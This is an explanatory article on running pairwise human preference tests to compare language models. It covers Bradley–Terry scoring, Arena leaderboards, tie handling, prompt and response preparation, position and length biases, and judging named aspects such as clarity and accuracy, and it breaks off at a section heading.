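# Pairwise human preference tests for comparing language model outputs: named aspects, ties and annotator differences

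## What a pairwise preference test is and what it measures

A pairwise human preference test compares two language models by asking people which model's responses they prefer. Each person reads a prompt (the text that a user sends to a model) and one response from each model, without knowing which model wrote which. The person then says which response is better, or that neither is. Judgments from many people on many prompts give an estimate of how often people prefer one model to the other. Developers use these tests to decide whether to replace a model with a new version, and public leaderboards use them to rank models from competing companies.

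Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A explains in two dense paragraphs that the starch in bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature. Response B says in three short sentences that dry air is the cause. An annotator (anyone who compares responses, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user) reads the two side by side, without model names, and answers the question "Which response is better overall?" by picking B. That answer is one judgement. Further questions can cover aspects, which are named qualities such as clarity or accuracy. B probably wins on clarity too. A should win on accuracy because recrystallisation is the main cause, but an annotator who doesn't know that may well call it a tie.

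Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give a practical reason for asking people to compare two responses instead of scoring each one, which is that it is hard to get many different users to score by the same standard. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a five, yet each can still say which of two answers they prefer. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either response is, because people can prefer one to the other whether both are terrible or both are excellent.

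### Whose preference, and over which prompts

The test estimates the average preference we would find if we repeatedly picked a random person from some population and a random prompt from some collection, then showed that person the two models' responses. This average can change if the people or prompts change, even if both models stay the same. The claim "B is better" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population and the kind of prompts.

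Model rankings can depend heavily on the prompts used. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks 53 models separately by prompt topic, using 135,634 judgements that users of the public voting site Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena) made between April and July 2025. For home maintenance or applied engineering, the order was close to the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. Three of the eight Claude models in the data reached the top five in that topic, though none made the overall top 20. A model called minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

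Some of this reshuffling must be noise, because a narrow topic has fewer judgements and its ranking is less stable. But noise doesn't explain minimax-m1's mathematics result of 138 wins and 30 losses. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, about 30% of which concerned software and AI development.

Differences between annotators are harder to measure from the same data. On a site like this, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, so programmers judge the answers to their own questions. If a ranking changes on coding prompts, the cause might be the task or the kind of people who ask about it. Separating the two requires having different people judge responses to the same prompts.

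### From psychophysics to chatbots

Psychologists had long asked people which of two weights felt heavier or which of two lights looked brighter. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* extended this method to things that no instrument can measure, such as the quality of schoolwork or opinions on disputed public issues. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. The weaker of two pieces of schoolwork will therefore sometimes win, and how often it wins indicates how close the two are in quality.

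The formula that most people now use has a different origin. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to describe "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor has a strength, a positive number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

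P(B beats A) = b / (a + b)

A competitor with twice its opponent's strength wins two contests in three. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every strength changes nothing.

With two language models, the Bradley–Terry formula only restates a win rate, but it becomes useful when there are many. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and the formula describes all of them with 49 free numbers, including pairs that nobody has compared. If B is twice as strong as A, and C is three times as strong as A, then C should beat B in three contests out of five. This prediction assumes that the competitors line up in a single order, which can be false. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one and loses to another, so no set of strengths reproduces the results. The basic formula also doesn't allow ties, though statisticians have since extended it to include them.

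Outside the laboratory, the design became familiar as the consumer taste test, in which people try two unmarked cups and answer one question. Researchers who built dialogue systems adopted it because a conversation has no single correct reply to check an answer against. Researchers later used preferences to train models too. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, annotators ranked responses to the same prompt, and the company used the rankings to train a second model that predicts which response people will prefer. It then trained the language model to produce responses that this predictor scores highly. Fang and colleagues explain that in the standard version of the method, the predictor is itself a Bradley–Terry model that assigns strengths to individual responses rather than language models.

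### Chatbot Arena and the company Arena

Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting pairwise votes from the public in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide after one exchange can keep chatting until they can pick a winner, and the models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. They had also replaced chess-style Elo ratings with Bradley–Terry strengths, which they considered better for statistical estimation.

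The procedure has hardly changed since, judging by Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (last updated in November 2026), but the organisation around it has changed a great deal. According to Arena's chronology, the project became a company in the spring of 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. In January 2026 it dropped the "LM" from its name. In June its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million, more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million monthly visitors. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that this income depends on customer usage and does not recur automatically. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series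 B* (2026). By then Arena also measured factuality and performance on long tasks, and had just released an index of how far AI systems depart from human values in real use.

Arena, the best-known preference test in the field, is now a business, and the laboratories whose models it ranks are among the customers it seeks. According to its *FAQ*, developers can enter unreleased models under codenames and try out several variants, and a variant's score goes on the public leaderboard if the developer releases it and it meets Arena's policy. Every score contains some luck, so even an honest developer who tries ten variants and releases the top scorer has partly selected for luck. Arena replied in June 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so no model can prepare for them however many variants its developer tests. Fresh prompts prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the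 highest of ten scores still contains luck, which votes cast after the release will gradually dilute.

### How a commissioned test differs

Someone who has to choose between two particular models can commission a test instead. The person commissioning it fixes the prompts in advance, recruits annotators with known backgrounds, sets how much work each one does and decides which questions they answer. Several annotators judge the same pair of responses, so the commissioning person can see how much they disagree, whereas a prompt on an open site typically gets one vote, from the person who wrote it.

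An open site also has to work with whatever prompts and votes its users submit. Arena lets people vote as often as they like, but its rankings count only votes cast while the models are still anonymous. The totals that Angelopoulos gives work out at roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some modes of the site have no voting. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were just a greeting such as "hi there", and 205 versions of a popular trick question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Someone commissioning a test would remove most of those prompts. When the prompt was a greeting, the responses often hardly differed, but users still named a winner 79% of the time.

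But the open site has advantages. The voter knows what the prompt was for, whereas a hired annotator has to guess what would have helped the person who wrote it. The site also collects far more votes than most budgets could pay for. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had an average of about 8,000 votes per model. Chiang and colleagues also report that its voters agreed well with expert raters.

An open site estimates the preferences of the people who choose to visit and vote, on whatever prompts they type. A commissioned test estimates the preferences of people like those in its annotator pool (the group from which it draws annotators), on prompts like those on its list. Either group may differ from the people who will use the model, but in a commissioned test someone is responsible for choosing annotators who resemble those users.

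### A worked example

In a hypothetical commissioned trial, a developer compares its deployed model, A, with a possible replacement, B. It assembles 200 prompts and collects both models' responses to each. For each pair of responses, annotators say which is better overall, which is clearer and which is more accurate, and they may call a tie on any of these questions. Each of the 20 annotators judges 30 pairs, and three different annotators judge every pair, which makes 600 judgements on each question.

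| Question | B better | A better | Tie | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 270 | 210 | 120 | 600 |
| Clarity | 300 | 180 | 120 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 90 | 150 | 360 | 600 |

There are three common ways to reduce a row of this table to one number, and they differ in how they count ties.

*Net preference* is the number of judgements for B minus the number for A, divided by all judgements, ties included. It runs from −1, when every judgement is for A, to 1, when every judgement is for B. The overall net preference here is (270 − 210) / 600 = 0.10.

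The *win rate with ties as half a win* gives B one point for each win and half a point for each tie: (270 + 60) / 600 = 0.55. This is the net preference on another scale, obtained by adding 1 to the net preference and halving the result. An even contest scores 0.50.

The *preference margin*, written δ, is B's share of the decisive judgements, those that name a winner rather than a tie, minus one half. Overall, B won 270 of the 480 decisive judgements, so δ = 270/480 − 0.5 = 0.0625. B's share, 0.5625, is also its chance of winning in a Bradley–Terry model that ignores ties, with the strengths of B and A in the ratio 9 to 7.

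A ten-point lead, a 55% win rate and a 56% win rate can all be accurate summaries of the same 600 judgements. The choice between them is mostly a matter of presentation here, but the choice of measure matters more for the individual aspects. Net preference is 0.20 for clarity and −0.10 for accuracy, while the margin δ is 0.125 for clarity and −0.125 for accuracy. A's advantage in accuracy is therefore as large as B's advantage in clarity by the margin, but only half as large by net preference, because annotators named a winner on accuracy in only 240 judgements, against 480 on clarity. The margin is useful for finding out how people choose when they see a difference, but finding out how often the choice of model would matter to them at all requires counting the ties.

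The annotators tend to prefer B overall and on clarity, but A on accuracy. A lead of 60 judgements in 600 might be partly due to chance. The 360 ties on accuracy could mean that the responses were equally correct, or that the annotators couldn't tell which was more accurate. The developer can't say whether B is the better model until it finds out which explanation is right.

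## Preparing the prompts and responses and presenting them fairly

### Comparing two responses or rating each one

The developer in the worked example could have shown its annotators one response at a time and asked for a score out of five. People usually agree more when they compare items than when they score them one at a time, although much of the evidence comes from material other than chatbot answers.

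Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists each score 50 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and, after two days off, compare the same paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each person's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the ranking of that person's whole panel. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Some specialists also scored more generously than others, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65.

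This study concerns images, which people take in much faster than two long answers. The comparisons also took 108 of the 115 hours of work, so some of the advantage might come from the larger number of judgements. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues used each specialist's scores to infer which painting in each pair the specialist considered better. All five specialists agreed on 29% of pairs by their scores, and on 42% when they compared the paintings directly.

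*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for text. Practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. On a measure of how often a single judgement put the better-made document ahead, comparing documents scored 0.669 and rating them against a detailed list of criteria scored 0.542. Comparing also took less than half the time.

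For translation the gain was smaller and depended on whether people marked errors or only picked the better translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors, first in one translation at a time and then in two side by side. Marking errors side by side took about 20% more time and raised agreement from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese into English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English into German, on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Translators who only picked the better of two translations took about 60% less time than those who marked errors in one translation. Their agreement was 0.238 and 0.240 for the same two language pairs, hardly better than for marking errors one translation at a time.

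Researchers on dialogue systems had already found that neither approach is always best. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five methods on chatbots of that period. When two models differed mainly in size, scores given at the end of a conversation separated them slightly better than comparisons did. But when the models differed only in that one had a minimum reply length, that model won 73–85% of side-by-side comparisons and only 52–65% when the researchers calculated win rates from separate ratings.

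A response that seems complete on its own can look thin beside a longer one. Annotators therefore judge a response partly by the one it is paired with, and a model's results against one model may not show how it would do against another.

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, let expert assessors answer that both responses had failed, and the assessors did so in 14.4% of judgements in one comparison. A developer that needs to know whether B is good enough to release should also ask about each response separately, for example whether the annotator would accept it as an answer.

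### Choosing the prompts

The simplest way to get a representative list is to draw prompts at random from the ones that users already send. If 30% of the developer's traffic is about coding, about 60 of its 200 prompts should be too. The developer should remove personal information and empty greetings before sampling. If the product has no users, the developer has to ask people like its intended users to write prompts for tasks they actually have. In both cases, the developer should finalize the list before anyone reads the responses, so that nobody is tempted to drop the prompts on which the favoured model did badly.

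Choosing prompts because users complained about A's answers can also bias the test against A. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of those answers were worse than A's usual ones. If the test reuses the logged answers, B will probably win even if it is identical to A. Generating fresh answers from A fixes this problem, but the prompts were still selected for A's weak spots and not for B's.

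Sencar and colleagues avoided this problem. For their training data, they had kept only prompts on which at least one model gave an unacceptable answer, but for the evaluation, the team leaders wrote 150 new prompts without first looking for failures. They also checked for overlap with the training data, because a model has an unfair advantage on prompts it was trained on. Six of the new prompts closely rephrased a training prompt, and leaving them out would have lowered the trained model's win rate by at most two percentage points.

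Evaluators can also save money by selecting the prompts on which two models' responses differ most. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked prompts by this difference, using the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. Annotators called up to 54% fewer ties among the top fifth of prompts than in a random sample. This helps show which model is ahead, but the result then describes prompts on which the models differ most, not prompts in general.

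In the worked example, 60% of accuracy judgements were ties and net preference was −0.10. If selection halved the ties to 30%, and annotators still chose B in 37.5% of decisive judgements, net preference would be 0.70 × (0.375 − 0.625) = −0.175. A's lead would look almost twice as large, although neither model had changed.

### Collecting the responses

Each model should answer each prompt once, and that answer should go into the test. Selecting from even two answers has a large effect on the result. Suppose A and B are the same model, but someone generates two answers from B and keeps the better one. If annotators always recognise the better answer, B will win two-thirds of the comparisons, because B produced two of the three answers and each is equally likely to be the best.

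Evaluators should rerun a prompt after a network error, using the same rule for both models. They should keep refusals and answers cut off by the product's length limit, since users would get them too.

Decoding settings control how a model turns its probabilities into text. The best known is temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and higher values make its choices more random. Boubdir and colleagues followed the published guidance for each model, so some ran at zero, others at 0.7 and others at 1. The same temperature can suit one model and harm another, so using one value for every model is not necessarily fairer. A developer choosing a product should use the settings it would deploy.

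The same question arises for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. If the developer has spent a year adjusting its system prompt to A, giving the same text to B puts B at a disadvantage. Writing a new one for B makes the test a comparison of two complete products, which is probably what a developer wants when deciding whether to replace A. A researcher interested in the models themselves may prefer a short, neutral system prompt for both.

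Default settings can also bias a comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons by users of the company's own chat application, which displays Markdown symbols as headings, lists and bold type. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown when called through their programming interface, and Scale AI didn't instruct them to. They tended to rank lower but gained when the company adjusted its scores for formatting, so some of their deficit came from how the company had set up the test.

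### One reply or a whole conversation

The hypothetical trial compares single replies, which suits a question about stale bread. It can't show whether a model's later replies contradict its earlier ones or fail to account for what the user said ten minutes before. Testing for these faults requires whole conversations, which are harder to compare because two models rarely get the same one.

One solution is to send each of a user's messages to both models. Compar:IA, the French government's public arena, does this when a user continues a conversation, as *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes. Neither model can then look better because it got an easier user, and the two contexts differ only in the models' replies.

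The disadvantage is that each user message has to reply to two models at once. If A asks what kind of bread it is and B gives advice immediately, "sourdough" answers A's question but makes little sense as a reply to B. Users will probably learn to write messages that fit both conversations, such as "tell me more". A model that asks good questions then gets little credit for them, because users can't easily answer them in a message that also goes to the other model.

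Giving both models a shared history makes their contexts identical. In one of Smith and colleagues' methods, a person chatting with the system chose between two replies at every turn, and both models continued the conversation from the chosen reply. Scale AI does much the same, except that after a tie it keeps the reply from the model that the user was already talking to. With a shared history, each choice compares replies to the same conversation, but a model that loses a turn with a bad reply doesn't have to continue from it, because the other model's better reply takes its place.

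Annotators can instead read two complete conversations, each between one model and one person. Each conversation is natural, but the two people may have said different things, which adds noise. Smith and colleagues used both this method and turn-by-turn choices to compare a model with dialogue training and one without. In the turn-by-turn test, where the model that won the most turns won the conversation, the trained model won 85–93% of the time. When annotators read whole conversations, it won only 54–70% of the time. The researchers suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone taking part in the conversation than to someone who reads it afterwards.

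Comparing individual turns can also be misleading. The larger of two models did very badly on its first reply, perhaps because it used "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the smaller one.

A compromise that takes less work is to stop each logged conversation after a random user message and have both models write the next reply. But if the logs come from a product that runs model A, they contain A's earlier replies, so B has to continue a conversation that A started.

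### Hiding which model wrote which response

Annotators who know that B is the new model may favour it or look harder for its faults. The developer should remove the names above the responses and also search the text, because models sometimes name themselves or their makers. If a response contains such a name, the developer should either replace it with a neutral term or drop the pair. It's best to leave out prompts such as "Who made you?" unless the test is partly about the answer.

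Annotators who use A every day may also recognise its responses by their usual opening or frequent emoji. At the end of the session, the developer can ask annotators which responses they think came from A. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and their judgements may partly reflect their opinion of the company that makes A.

The two responses should appear in the same font and window, and at the same moment. On Scale AI's site, responses appear as the models generate them, and users tended to prefer the slower one. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, but says an unmeasured difference could also explain the result. In a commissioned test, generating every response beforehand can remove any effect of waiting time.

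### Left and right

Annotators may favour the response on one side, or the one they read last. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) gave people two responses one after the other, as text or speech, and varied the order. The second response scored 2.61 points higher on a 100-point scale, and this effect did not clearly differ between text and speech. The effect is small, but the difference between two good models may be smaller.

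The remedy is to choose the left-right order at random for each judgement. Choosing it once for each pair of responses is weaker, because all three annotators would then see that pair in the same order. The developer can also balance the order so that each annotator sees B on the left in 15 of their 30 pairs.

Suppose the 480 decisive judgements on the overall question in the worked example divide as follows.

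| Position of B | B wins | A wins | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 147 | 93 | 61% |
| Right | 123 | 117 | 51% |
| Both together | 270 | 210 | 56% |

The developer would have measured a lead of 61 to 39 if B had always been on the left, and almost no difference if B had always been on the right. Randomising the sides brings the average close to what people would choose if they favoured neither side.

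Logistic regression estimates the two effects separately. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let x be +1 when B is on the left and −1 when B is on the right. Then

log-odds that the left response wins = α + βx

The intercept α is the side preference, and β is B's advantage over A. When B is on the left, the left response wins with log-odds ln(147/93) = 0.458, which equals α + β. When B is on the right, the left response is A's and wins with log-odds ln(117/123) = −0.050, which equals α − β. Half the sum of the two equations gives α = 0.204, and half their difference gives β = 0.254. The left response would therefore win about 55% of decisive judgements if the two models were equally good. Without a side preference, B would win about 56% of decisive judgements, almost the same as its share in the table.

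This intercept is an average, so it can be near zero even if half the annotators strongly favour the left and half the right. These annotators add noise, but if the order is random they don't systematically help either model.

Readers can infer a side preference from a published dataset only if they know how the outputs were assigned to sides. In Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, individual specialists picked the painting labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time. They may have preferred that side, or the better paintings may have been in position A more often. An even split can be just as uninformative. On Compar:IA, model A won 49.94% of decisive votes, and Zilinskas and colleagues note that this fits the dataset's balanced design.

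### Length and formatting

Confidence and flattery can also sway annotators, but length and formatting are the easiest features to count. On Scale AI's site, a response that was 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that responses with more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference (a typical-sized gap between two responses). The figure fell to 19% when their regression included other formatting, and to 11% when it also included length and features of the language. Length itself added 8% to the odds. Long responses tend to contain more bold text and lists, so it is hard to tell whether voters were responding to length, bold text or lists.

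A developer can try to make the responses alike in format and length before anyone judges them, by displaying both as plain text or instructing both models to write about 150 words. It could also keep only pairs of similar length, but that discards the prompts on which the models differ most in length. Instructions don't guarantee equal lengths either. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a study of training rather than preference, includes a condition with a target of 800 characters, in which the median length was 620 characters for one trained version and 1,062 for the original model.

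The alternative is to leave the responses alone and adjust for their differences afterwards. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this as "style control", and according to *RSI Arena* (2026) it has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The method adds four measurements to the Bradley–Terry model: the response's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each measurement f, the regression uses

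z = (f for the left response − f for the right response) / (sum of the two)

and then rescales z so that the four are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for more between short responses. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, responses of 500 and 520 tokens are roughly equal in length, while one of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. The values of z for these pairs are about 0.02 and 0.33 in size. The full regression is

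log-odds that the left response wins = β(left model) − β(right model) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is the logarithm of a model's Bradley–Terry strength, and each γ measures how strongly a style feature is associated with winning. The regression can estimate both because a model's responses vary in length from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often when its response is unusually long compared with its opponent's, γ for length will be positive. The β values describe how the models would compare if their responses had the same style.

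When Li and colleagues first applied this, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other three features. A later version added emoji and tone, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, compared with 0.029 for headings.

The developer in the worked example can add a length term, γz, to the regression that already includes a side preference. Suppose B's response is two-thirds as long as A's on a typical pair. With B on the left, z = (2 − 3) / (2 + 3) = −0.2. If the fitted γ is 0.5 for the unscaled z, B's shorter length lowers its log-odds of being preferred by 0.1. At equal length, B's observed advantage of about 0.25 would become about 0.35, and its expected share of decisive judgements would rise from 56% to 59%.

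### When length is part of quality

The adjusted figure is fairer to B only if the extra text in A's responses did not improve them, and extra text often does improve a response. A worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and more useful to a student. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that explaining the reasoning could increase both length and quality. Smith and colleagues' comparison comes closer to an experiment because it used two versions of the same model that differed only in minimum reply length. But annotators explaining their choices often used words such as "information" and "detailed", so they may have liked the added content.

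*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how easily length can be confused with content, although its graders were language models with a list of criteria rather than human annotators. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with typical rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74, but they also covered more of the criteria. Whole sets of answers averaging about 230 and about 520 characters had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868. Someone who saw only the correlations might have corrected for a length bias that wasn't there.

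Adjusting for length can also remove part of the difference that the test was meant to measure, because length depends partly on which model wrote the response. B may be better partly because its responses are concise, or A because its responses cover more cases. Adjusting for other features can cause the same problem. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences, adjusts for citations as well as length and formatting. A doctor who wants to check a dose has a good reason to prefer the answer with a citation, so it seems odd to treat that preference as a matter of style.

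Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for all their features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This makes sense for a commissioned test too. If users will see A and B exactly as the annotators did, the raw result better predicts which they will prefer, but the adjusted result is more useful if the developer plans to change the length or formatting before release.

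The developer can also have B answer the same prompts twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to write more fully, and ask annotators to compare the two versions. If they prefer the fuller one, the developer knows that changing the instruction would help B. To find out whether annotators liked the added facts or just the added length, the developer would need a third version that is longer but adds no information.

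## Asking for judgements on named aspects

When annotators only vote on which response is better, the developer doesn't know why they chose it. Someone who picks B's answer about stale bread may like its short sentences, or may believe its wrong explanation. In the first case the developer could simply shorten A's answers, but in the second the vote is a reason to worry about B. Asking separately which response is clearer and which is more accurate helps to distinguish these cases.

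Annotators prefer one response to another for many different reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs on which annotators had disagreed in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements, formatting in 20%, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and errors in 14%. As an example of a difference in length, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. The researchers inferred these reasons by reading the responses, whereas in a test with named aspects, annotators are asked about them directly.

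Judgements on aspects can also help explain an evenly split overall vote. According to ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, written for the food industry, an even split between two products that clearly differ in flavour or texture strongly suggests two groups of consumers with opposite tastes. Similarly, if outputs A and B get equal votes but nearly everyone finds A more detailed, perhaps half the annotators want detail and half don't. Or perhaps nobody cares about the detail, but then many annotators should call a tie overall.

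Two models can also have different strengths that an overall ranking doesn't show. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a test of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the US and UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once. They then said which model was better, or called a tie, on four aspects and overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on every question, but Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning and eighth on communication style.

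### Choosing the aspects

The simplest way to choose aspects is to start with what the product is for. An assistant that explains everyday science needs to be accurate and clear, while one that drafts condolence letters needs the right tone. An aspect belongs in the test if some result on it could change the developer's decision. For example, a developer who would release model B whatever the result on politeness can leave that question out.

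Asking more questions about each pair makes a test more expensive. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had annotators answer five questions about each pair and explain each answer in two or three sentences. This took an average of 12 minutes per pair at about $25 an hour, or about $5 per pair. At that rate, the 600 pair readings in the worked example would cost $3,000. Dropping the written explanations would save much of this. Testing more aspects also makes a fluke result more likely, and the significance test has to allow for that.

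A developer that doesn't know what its users care about can run a pilot. It could ask a few dozen people to compare responses and explain their choices in their own words, then group the explanations. Or it could have people rate many qualities and apply factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quality.

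Petrova and colleagues derived HUMAINE's aspects by factor analysis. In their pilot, 514 people in the US each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or following up on a job application, with a different model for each task. They rated every conversation on 30 qualities. The researchers had expected five underlying aspects, but the fitted correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, came out at 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the analysis was trying to separate two things that the ratings didn't separate. The team settled on four aspects:

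- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

Participants in the pilot rated reasoning and effectiveness too similarly to justify two questions, but the two may still be different qualities. A participant who enjoyed a conversation may have given it high marks for everything, and factor analysis would then merge qualities that differ. Someone who needs to know about accuracy should keep the accuracy question, even if accuracy ratings in the pilot closely followed helpfulness ratings.

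In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that each of them independently answered questions on three broad aspects (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness) and on overall preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, they also marked whether the response they preferred was significantly or only slightly better. Because four people answered the same questions about each pair, researchers can use MultiPref to study how one person's answers relate to another's.

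### Wording each question

An annotator should be able to answer each question without first deciding which response is better overall. HUMAINE's question on trust, ethics and safety makes this hard because it covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. A participant who found one model more transparent and the other safer would probably have called a tie despite seeing two differences.

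Splitting a broad question helps, but even a single word can be ambiguous. Mikhailov and colleagues ask "Which response is more truthful?" Suppose one response makes two true statements and the other makes ten, of which one is false. An annotator who counts errors will choose the shorter response, while one who counts useful facts may choose the longer. For the worked example, the developer could use these wordings:

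| Aspect | Question | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Which response is easier to understand? | Assume that everything in both responses is true. |
| Accuracy | Which response has fewer or less serious factual errors? | Check anything you are unsure of. Ignore style and how much each response covers. |

The question should also make clear whether it asks for a description or a preference. "Which response is more detailed?" asks for a description, so even annotators who dislike detail can answer it correctly. "Which response has the better level of detail?" asks what they prefer. ASTM's standard for paired preference tests allows a question about either overall preference or preference for one attribute. Developers who want to know why people disagree will probably learn more by asking for both a description of each attribute and an overall preference.

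An example from PRIMEAPE shows annotators can separate aspects when the questions are narrow enough. A user asked what the actor Chris Tucker's first film was. One response correctly named *House Party 3*. The other named *Friday*, then said this wasn't his first film and named *Panther*. The annotator preferred the correct response on truthfulness and overall but called a tie on relevance, because both responses addressed the question. The annotator also called a tie on naturalness, although the second response contradicts itself within two sentences, which doesn't seem very natural.

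### The halo effect

Even with well-worded questions, a general impression can influence every answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike, who named it, observed in 1920 that people who rated someone's separate qualities tended to think of that person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced each rating. Similarly, an annotator who likes B's friendly tone may judge B more accurate without checking any facts. The developer would then see B ahead on several aspects and mistake one impression for several pieces of evidence.

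Ratings of different aspects are correlated. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of models that converse in speech, reports ratings of 776 conversations with seven models.

Ratings of naturalness, understanding, quality and effectiveness each had a correlation between 0.63 and 0.78 with overall satisfaction. When the ratings were averaged by model, the correlations were all at least 0.949. These correlations don't prove a halo effect, because a model that understands the user better will probably also give better answers.

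There is no standard calculation for detecting halo. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who assess performance in simulations, looks at how much each rater's scores vary within one performance, since a rater with a strong halo effect scores everything similarly. In a pairwise test, the developer can count how often each annotator names the same winner on every question. If one annotator does this on 28 of 30 pairs and most others do it on about ten, that annotator's aspect judgements probably add little to their overall vote.

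A better check relies on having several annotators judge the same pair. Suppose the clarity and accuracy judgements in the worked example are as follows.

| | B more accurate | A more accurate | Tie on accuracy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B clearer | 60 | 60 | 180 | 300 |
| A clearer | 10 | 60 | 110 | 180 |
| Tie on clarity | 20 | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| All | 90 | 150 | 360 | 600 |

Among annotators who named a winner on accuracy, 60 of the 120 who found B clearer chose B as more accurate (50%), but only 10 of the 70 who found A clearer did (14%). This gap of 36 percentage points shows that the clarity and accuracy judgements are linked. The developer can repeat the calculation, pairing each annotator's accuracy judgement with a different annotator's clarity judgement of the same two responses. If the gap stays near 36 points, the clearer responses probably are more accurate. If it falls to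 5, most of the link comes from individual annotators' impressions.

The gap will usually shrink a little even without a halo effect, because annotators disagree about clarity. This check also misses a halo that all the annotators share. If bold headings make everyone think a response is accurate, one annotator's clarity judgement will predict another's accuracy judgement very well. The review *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but their ratings still showed halo effects.

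Annotators may share a halo effect, in which their opinion of one aspect influences their judgement of another. To test for this, the developer can make a few pairs of responses with identical facts but different formatting. The responses in each pair are equally accurate, so if annotators consistently judge one format more accurate, the formatting must be the cause. The developer can also introduce one factual error into a response, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether annotators who notice the error now judge the response less clear.

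If the halo effect is strong, the surest remedy is to have different annotators judge each aspect. One group judges only clarity and another only accuracy, so nobody's view of one can affect their answer on the other, but twice as many people have to read each pair.

### Whether the overall question comes first or last

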